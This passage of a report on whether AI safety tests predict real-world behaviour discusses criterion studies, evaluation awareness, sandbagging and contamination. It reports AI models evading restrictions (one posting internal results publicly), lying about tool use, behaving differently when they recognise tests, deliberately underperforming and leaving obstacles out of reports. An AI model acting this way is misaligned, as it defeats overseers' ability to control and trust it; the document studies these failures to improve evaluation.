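|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 8.7 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 18.2 per cent | 11 per cent |

The tests are equally accurate in every row. If only 0.2 per cent of the systems an authority approves are unsafe, the reason may just be that its applicants are careful. When unsafe systems are rare, most refusals are mistakes, which will create pressure to relax the rules.

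Nobody knows the base rate for AI systems, and it can change quickly. A new generation of models with unfamiliar abilities could move an authority from the second row to the third even if its tests stayed the same. Repeated applications also make it more likely that an unsafe system will be approved. If a developer submits an unsafe system five times with trivial changes, and each result is independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one version will pass. An authority should count every attempt and ask what the developer changed.

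The catch rate of 80 per cent also needs evidence. The company can measure it by planting faults in copies of its agent, such as a rule that lets two £30 refunds through, and counting how many its testers find. If they find 40 of 50, the rate is 80 per cent, with a confidence interval of 66 to 90. If 10 per cent of the systems tested are unsafe, between 1.2 and 4 per cent of those approved would then be unsafe. The true share is probably near the top of that range or above it, because planted faults are likely to be easier to find than faults nobody thought of.

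## Finding out whether passing predicts performance and conduct in use

The broadband company needs a criterion study to find out whether an agent that passes will treat real customers correctly. The study compares test results with an outcome that matters to those customers. Planting faults shows only how many known defects the company's testers catch.

### Designing a criterion study

The company first has to choose an outcome. A better one than the number of complaints about refunds is the share of refunds that an experienced adviser finds wrong after recalculating each one from the account. Complaints are easy to count, but a customer who gets £20 too much will rarely complain, and many who get too little won't notice. The adviser should check a random sample of conversations, because those that lead to complaints aren't typical.

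The outcome must also be independent of the test. The adviser shouldn't know the agent's score or use the test's answer key. If the key is wrong about late fees and the agent makes the same mistake, marking live conversations with that key would make the agent look accurate in use as well.

The company should study the product that customers use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depends on whether it can search the web and on how people access it. Evaluators often connect to a model directly through a programming interface, while the public uses a website or app, so the evaluators' score may describe a system that no customer uses.

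The company should then write down a forecast before launch. Its agent got six of 200 test conversations wrong, which predicts an error rate of 3 per cent. Suppose the adviser checks 1,000 live refund conversations and finds 60 errors, or 6 per cent. The agent's error rate seems to have doubled in use, but with samples of these sizes a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. If the test had found 60 errors in 2,000 conversations, also 3 per cent, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A forecast based on a small test is therefore poor and also hard to prove wrong.

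The forecast needs a baseline for comparison, and the simplest is to assume that the new version will make as many errors as the version it replaces. If the test's forecast is no more accurate than that assumption, the company has learned nothing new about the error rate from the test.

Many tests deliberately include more hard cases than real traffic does, so their raw failure rates aren't forecasts of failure in use. Suppose the agent breaks its £50 limit in 2 per cent of tests in which a customer pleads, and never otherwise. If 5 per cent of real customers plead, the forecast is 0.05 × 0.02, or ten breaches in 10,000 conversations. Yu and colleagues made a similar adjustment to a publicly available safety benchmark. Models refused requests for sexual content about as often as requests involving violence and extremism, but people ask for sexual content much more often, so the estimated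 exposure to it was about ten times as high. The estimate depends on a public collection of chatbot conversations, which Yu and colleagues warn may not be representative.

A company with several versions of its agent can also check whether the test ranks them in the same order as their results in use. This takes more versions than most companies have, because with only five, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7 per cent of the time.

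When the outcome depends on what people do with an AI system's answers, researchers can follow users instead. They randomly assign some people to use the system and others to do without it, then compare the results. This design needs only one system, and it shows whether people do better with the system than without it.

### Why such studies are rare

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. Few researchers have measured the gap directly, partly because models don't stay in use for long. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The company that commissioned a test may have replaced the system twice by the time researchers publish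 the results.

Developers also hold most of the data on how people use their systems, and privacy limits what they can share. Outside researchers can recruit volunteers but seldom see ordinary use. As in licensing, systems that fail rarely go into use, so researchers can study only a narrow range of scores.

Rare outcomes also take a long time to observe. If the company's agent handles 10,000 refund conversations a month and breaks a rule once in every 10,000, the company would need more than eight years to see 100 breaches. Common outcomes are easier to count, but experts often disagree about which answers are failures.

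### Members of the public using medical chatbots

The clearest evidence that a good test score can fail to predict performance in use comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

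Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

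The transcripts show where the information got lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, and they often missed it because users hadn't described all their symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct, compared with 39 per cent of the conditions that users finally listed. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

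Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions, drawn from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations. In some scenarios, models scored above 80 per cent on the related questions, but fewer than 20 per cent of their users succeeded.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios. For choosing a course of action, when the simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two or three points higher. The simulated patients' choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model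 and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill or frightened, and the researchers measured agreement with doctors rather than health outcomes. But these limitations don't justify inferring safe advice from an examination score, because the model could name conditions on its own, whereas the approval would have been for patients using it.

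The result also depends on who the users are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin problems. A model's help improved their accuracy but also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong. Doctors can judge a suggestion better than most patients can, so an approval for use by doctors needs its own evidence and shouldn't extend to the public.

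The broadband company's customers are more like the patients than the doctors. Before launch, the company could ask 200 people to use the agent, without a script, to sort out a problem on an invented account. It would then measure whether they get the right refund and understand what they have agreed to.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A criterion study can show whether a model that scores high on a test of a dangerous ability would actually help someone who wants to do harm. Leading models do better than experts on benchmarks about laboratory procedures, which has raised fears that they could help beginners produce dangerous viruses. Hong and colleagues tested whether models could help beginners in this way, using tasks that represent the laboratory work.

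The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them internet access and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had internet access alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their results didn't know which group they were in. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in research.

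Four people with AI help completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but with so few successes, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase. If AI help had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

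The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI help succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, and people with AI help got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

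The benchmarks seem to have overstated how much these models could help beginners. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, errors that a beginner can't easily spot, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people with AI help never showed a model a photograph of their work. More practised users might have benefited more from the same models.

An authority can't use this trial to clear a model released in 2026. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not apply to a worst case, because newer biology-specific models make fewer errors and beginners' ability to get help from models will probably change. They add that it may not apply to models combined with other tools, such as those that automate laboratory work. The trial does show that testers can get outcome data on a dangerous ability without waiting for anyone to misuse it. A larger trial with simpler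 tasks would have produced more successes and a more precise estimate.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, the natural outcome to measure is whether a program's maintainers would accept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with results on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in which OpenAI found faulty checks. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, without knowing whether a model or a person had written each one.

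As a baseline, METR also gave the maintainers 47 fixes that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so if maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate would be 50 per cent.

Even after the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some failed to solve the problem or broke something else, which is much more serious for a checklist entry such as "fixes software faults".

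The size of the gap is uncertain. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. METR also assumed that any fix that failed the automatic checks would fail human review. It tested this on 27 problems and found one where the checks had rejected a good fix. With so few problems, the true share of such cases could be as high as 19 per cent. Correcting for the observed share made little difference to the gap, but OpenAI's audit suggests that wrongful rejections may be more common among the problems that models often fail.

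METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. A company that plans to let an agent change software without review should still take the gap seriously, because nobody would catch the fixes that a maintainer would have refused.

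### Forecasting misconduct and checking the forecast

Behaviour items need a different outcome, how often a system misbehaves in ordinary use. The most thorough attempt to forecast this is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and remove details that identify users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A language model grader counts the replies that contain each kind of misconduct. After release, the researchers run the same grader on conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

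The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misconduct. The table shows five of these rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
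| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast, that lying about tools would triple, is impressive. The last, that calculator hacking would fall sharply, was badly wrong. Calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something, became three times as common, and its true rate was 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, which they consider fixable.

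OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. It acknowledges in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its report on the model's safety tests, that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9 per cent of the difficult prompts on violence and to none of those on non-violent wrongdoing. In use, the rates for the two categories were similar, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

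Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), while the difficult prompts predicted seven (54 per cent). The simulation is therefore more useful to a developer judging whether a new model will be worse than the last, but the number of changes is small and the researchers made the forecasts for two of the three releases retrospectively.

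The simulation did less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues had stated in advance that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than those earlier rates, but their planned statistical test didn't support this (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer for eight, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

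The study's forecast and actual rates of misconduct had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases, mostly because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting each one made the simulation look worse. The team therefore made the final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but not all of them existed before the release, which is when an approval decision needs them.

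A harder problem is that the forecast and the outcome depend on the same grader. If it misses half of all lies in both the simulated and the real conversations, the forecast will look perfect while the true rate is twice the forecast. OpenAI had checked its graders in earlier work, but people should also grade a random sample of real conversations. The commentary *GPT-5.5 The System Card* discusses tests on realistic traffic, which suggested that GPT-5.5 pretended to be human more often than its predecessor. OpenAI thought false alarms from the grader might explain such results and planned to investigate. The commentator replied that a developer should assume the worst until it has investigated, which is sensible if the model will be released before the investigation is finished.

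The simulation leaves out ChatGPT's business customers, conversations with attached files and anything that happens after the next reply. Its main advantage over invented tests is that it uses messages from real users, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

Outside auditors rarely have such messages, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. Such forecasts might help an auditor decide what to investigate, but they are too inaccurate to settle whether a model meets a limit of, say, ten cases per 100,000.

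### Conduct that appeared only in use

A forecast of known types of misconduct doesn't cover types that nobody thought to count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, OpenAI saw "novel failures" that its existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and paused access.

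Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. In one internal exercise, it was instructed to report its results only within the company, but it got past the restrictions and also posted them on a public website. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to something no one would have approved. The existing controls checked actions individually, so they were poorly suited to detecting such sequences.

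Replaying old conversations would probably have missed the problem too, because the earlier models hadn't kept working long enough to reach the same situations. Simulating the next reply also can't show what a model does after an hour of failed attempts. Williams and colleagues accept that old conversations may not bring out failures that depend on new abilities.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work. When OpenAI recreated a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

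OpenAI also says that models which improved on the incident-based tests behaved more safely in use, which is the relationship a criterion study should establish, but it gives no figures. A developer that uses the same incidents to design and test a safeguard will tend to overrate it. It would be better to hold some incidents back for testing, as the broadband company does when it checks its list of hazards against complaints it didn't use to draw up the list.

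### When waiting for outcomes could do serious harm

One objection to criterion studies is that some outcomes are too harmful to wait for. Nobody should release a model to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) answers this objection with a comparison to medicine. Early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials large enough to detect harm, with plans registered in advance.

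The comparison with drug trials supports larger tests and advance registration, but it doesn't justify exposing people to severe hazards to collect outcome data. Most of the harm in a drug trial falls on participants who have agreed to take the risk, whereas the victims of a misused AI system have not agreed to it. The objection is right that, for the most severe hazards, an authority has to decide without outcome data.

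An unvalidated test isn't necessarily good enough. If nobody has compared a low score on a break-in test with anything outside the test, the score is just as uncertain when the stakes are high. The company can limit what the agent can reach, or refuse approval until it has better evidence. It can also use substitutes for outcome data, provided it knows how each one can mislead.

Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. It works well for catching harms that are fairly common and reversible. If the broadband company starts with 1 per cent of its refund customers, it will have about 100 conversations in the first month. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in that time, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance. Early users may also differ from later ones, particularly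 if they are the company's own staff.

The effects of a limited release can spread beyond the trial. OpenAI quickly removed its model's public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That was harmless, but the result might have been harmful if the model had published customers' addresses. Before the first stage, the company needs to decide what the agent can affect outside the trial, which events will stop the trial, and who has the authority to stop it.

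Simulation avoids exposing anyone to harm, but its results have been mixed. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were poor predictors of real ones, while OpenAI's replayed conversations usefully forecast some kinds of misconduct. The studies measured different things, but a likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI used real people's messages, while a language model generated the simulated patients. The broadband company already has thousands of chats between customers and human advisers. It can give the agent the customer's side of a chat up to a given point and examine the next reply. It can't then continue with the customer's later messages, because those were replies to the human adviser.

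Agents that use other software are harder to simulate because each action changes what happens next. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the software's responses, using copies of the original program files and records of earlier responses. A second model tried to tell simulated work from real work. When the simulation used these files and records, the second model mistook it for real work 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6 per cent. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to a language model, but not that it predicts rare and serious misconduct.

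Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they provide more data. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends combining benchmark results with incident history, evidence about how people use the system and a statement of the remaining risk. The broadband company can record each refund above £50 that its payment software blocks. If the software has to block 40 such refunds a month and fails once in 1,000 attempts, the company should expect an improper payment about once every two years.

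That calculation assumes the block is equally likely to fail on every attempt. An agent that keeps trying different routes, as OpenAI's model did, may find one the block doesn't cover. The company should therefore investigate what led to the blocked attempts as well as count them. A fall in their number is reassuring only if the logs still record every attempt. Waymo's school bus violations show why a company should act on near misses before anyone is hurt.

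Experts can give a judgement on any hazard, even one that has never occurred. The biology trial provides a rare check on such judgements. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI help and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2 per cent (four of 77 people) and 6.6 per cent.

For a safety decision, overestimating a danger is usually less harmful than underestimating it, but nobody can count on experts to overestimate. The researchers in the same trial had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, but more than half of those without AI help managed it. The company should ask its experts for numerical forecasts and their reasons, and include some outcomes it can check within a few months. Someone who forecasts refund errors well has earned some trust about refunds,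 but it is much less certain that they can judge the chance of a break-in, because no one has had the opportunity to learn from being wrong about it.

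## Results from systems that recognise tests, train on them or change afterwards

Even if the broadband company's test is well designed, its results support approving the agent only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, was not trained on the test questions, and has not changed since the test.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

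Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". The count is a minimum, because the written reasoning doesn't include everything that influences the model. It also depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models produced such remarks less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition, while six OpenAI models did so in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at a safety test for coding agents.

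Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors.

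Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. But the scores depend on how testers ask. A set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's ability by up to 0.08. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs of test awareness there instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an internal signal in each of six open models separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The signal's strength for a prompt was also almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations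 below 0.19. A tester who finds no mention of a test in the answers therefore can't conclude that the model took the test for real use.

Models' measured awareness of being tested has generally risen. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's summary of its tests for deception, says that this growing awareness complicated the results of Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of test attempts in which the model mentioned being tested reportedly rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

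The newest reports continue the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These percentages come from different tests and definitions, so only comparisons within one series mean much. A single developer's measures can also conflict. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes two measures of that model's test awareness, one higher than for recent models and the other lower.

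In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for its approval because the model showed awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often said that it was being tested.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study published in November 2026. Two of the company's researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often coding agents respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

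The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought was being tested. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the latter case, they presumably treated the warning as one of the planted instructions. The difference does not prove that wrong guesses caused the failures, since confusing cases could produce both. The researchers also matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

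OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models which did better on the test tended to do better in use, so a developer could use the scores to compare models. But the developer couldn't forecast a model's rate in use by adjusting its score by a standard amount, because the gap between the two was more than three times as large for one model as for another.

Other experiments try to change a model's awareness of being tested directly. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers altered the internal signal for this awareness, which significantly affected safety behaviour, though the effect differed between models. Anthropic suppressed the signal in Claude Opus 4.6. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on other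 tests. Anthropic notes that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users.

There is also evidence that the effect is small. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who edited the reasoning of open models to add or remove remarks about being tested and found that the models' answers changed slightly at most. However, this finding concerns written remarks, which Heidari and colleagues' results suggest are a poor guide to what a model has recognised.

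A small experiment suggests that the effect of test awareness can change from one version of a model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts without the line and 53 per cent with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers only one task. If the result holds up, finding that awareness hardly affects one version is weak evidence that it will hardly affect the next.

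The broadband company can run a similar experiment on its £50 limit. It takes 600 test conversations, tells the agent that it is being tested in a randomly chosen half, and compares the breach rates. A difference would show that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent may also have recognised the unannounced tests. The company can also compare how often the agent attempts a refund above £50 in tests and with real customers who plead in similar ways.

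Li and colleagues recommend reporting test awareness next to every safety result. Suppose, for example, that the agent keeps to its limit in 300 test conversations but appears to have recognised 180 of them as tests. If its conduct in those 180 is no guide to its conduct with customers, only the other 120 count. At 95 per cent confidence, its breach rate with customers could then be as high as 2.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if all 300 counted. The upper limit would be higher still if the agent had recognised some of the 120 as tests without showing it.

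### Which entries awareness damages most

If a system recognises a test, this does little to weaken the evidence that it has a required ability. If the agent calculates a refund correctly because it has recognised a test, it has still shown that it can calculate the refund. It might take less care with real customers, but the company can check for this by sampling live refunds, as it should anyway.

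A behaviour item is more vulnerable to test recognition than a capability item because it concerns what a system chooses to do. An agent that keeps to its £50 limit only in tests can comply but doesn't do so in use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this.

Claims that a dangerous ability is absent face the opposite risk, that a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises two possible motives discussed in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or in order to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People can also instruct a model to underperform. In each case, the tester sees the same low score that a model without the ability would get.

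Evidence of sandbagging in released models is limited. Apollo Research reported that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed, but found low rates in GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, reports that the company's monitoring of internal use found no instances of sandbagging. This is only mildly reassuring, because staff mostly give a model ordinary work, and it would have more reason to hide a dangerous ability in other settings.

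The company can look for inconsistencies in the agent's results. If the agent fixes most ordinary faults in a practice copy of the payment software but never finds a security flaw that needs the same skills, the company should not yet conclude that the agent lacks the ability. It should repeat the test with a version that has no safety training, if the supplier will provide one, and compare the result with those of earlier versions. It should investigate any unexplained drop. Anthropic makes such drops easier to see by evaluating several versions of a model during training and considering the trend as well as the final result. These checks cannot rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because a model could underperform consistently. For a severe hazard, the company also needs limits that hold even if the agent has the ability.

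### Questions in the training data

A model can be aware of a test without having seen its questions before. It may also have seen them in training, which researchers call contamination. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) distinguishes levels of contamination by whether the training data includes the exact question, a reworded version, a worked solution method, or only a description and public discussion of the benchmark. Each level may affect the score differently.

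The most direct check for memorisation is to write a new test that matches the old one. Researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and called their version GSM1K. Some leading models did about as well on both, while some smaller models from the Phi and Mistral families did noticeably worse on the new questions. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old questions also tended to have bigger gaps between their two scores, as you would expect if they had partly memorised those questions. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that this doesn't rule out every other explanation.

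The broadband company could write 200 new refund conversations and compare the agent's results on them with its results on the original 200. Suppose the agent gets 97 per cent of the old ones right and 91 per cent of the new ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred comparisons. The new conversations may simply be harder, so the company should also give both sets to an older agent that can't have trained on either. If that agent finds them equally difficult, the newer agent's exposure to the original conversations is the likelier explanation.

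Software can check for contamination without new questions, but each method has limits. Some programs measure how much probability a model assigns to the text of a question. They need access to those probabilities and often miss reworded questions. Others search the training data, which most developers keep private. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore advise reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that applies only to the method and level of access used. The finding can also go out of date, because a later model may be trained on web pages that now contain the questions.

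Exposure can also happen during a test. Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, which requires a model to find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic later flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways in one configuration. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by nearly four times as much, so rerunning them gave a fairer result.

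### Training aimed at the list

Professional examiners face similar problems. A bar review course can improve a candidate's score and their work by teaching contract law, or improve only the score by teaching them to recognise the examiners' favourite answers. Stolen questions are worse, because a candidate can pass by memorising a few hundred answers. An AI developer can likewise train a model on the underlying skill, on the patterns of a test or on the test questions themselves, sometimes without meaning to. Leaks are a harder problem for AI because a question in a model's training data can affect every copy of that model, whereas a leaked exam question helps only the candidates who see it.

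Companies often want to train an agent to meet a checklist. If the agent breaks its £50 limit when customers plead, it should be trained not to, but the pleading test then no longer provides independent evidence. Apollo Research raises the same doubt about leading models. Their visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer, which could mean that they are learning to behave well or that they are learning to do whatever they predict a grader will reward. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo found that the training used for released models increases the tendency to seek such rewards.

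To find out whether an agent has learned the rule, the company should keep both individual conversations and whole kinds of pressure out of training. It might train the agent on customers who plead or lose their temper, then test it on customers who claim that a manager has already agreed. An agent that has learned the rule should cope with all of them, but one that has only learned to resist pleading may not.

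The company can protect its questions in several ways, which it will usually need to combine.

| Question set | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held out: set aside from the same pool before training begins | Practice on the exact questions | Close relatives stay in the training data, and the set wears out if developers keep using its results to guide fixes |
| Renewed: replaced at regular intervals | Leaks of older questions | Somebody must keep writing questions, and scores from different dates are hard to compare |
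| Private: seen only by the evaluator | Copying from public sources | Outsiders can't check the questions for faults |

Keeping test questions private seriously limits outside checks for faults. Outside engineers could review faulty tasks only in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. If the company rents the model, each test also sends the private questions to the supplier's computers, so the company should get a written promise that the supplier won't keep them or train on them.

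Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of questions with fresh ones that the developer hasn't seen, and dating each release. Evaluators can then use the stable questions to check whether a new version has changed, and the fresh ones to check whether the stable ones have leaked.

### Changes after approval

An approval is based on the system as it was on the day of the test, which may later change. Waymo's school bus violations began with an update to how its cars predicted other road users' movements. A longer memory, another tool, new instructions or a new group of users can matter as much as a new model version. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's own app than without them. A business that uses the model with its own instructions can't assume the app's results apply to its product.

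Updates can also make a model worse in some ways while most of its test scores stay about the same. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training, and it adjusted what they refuse.

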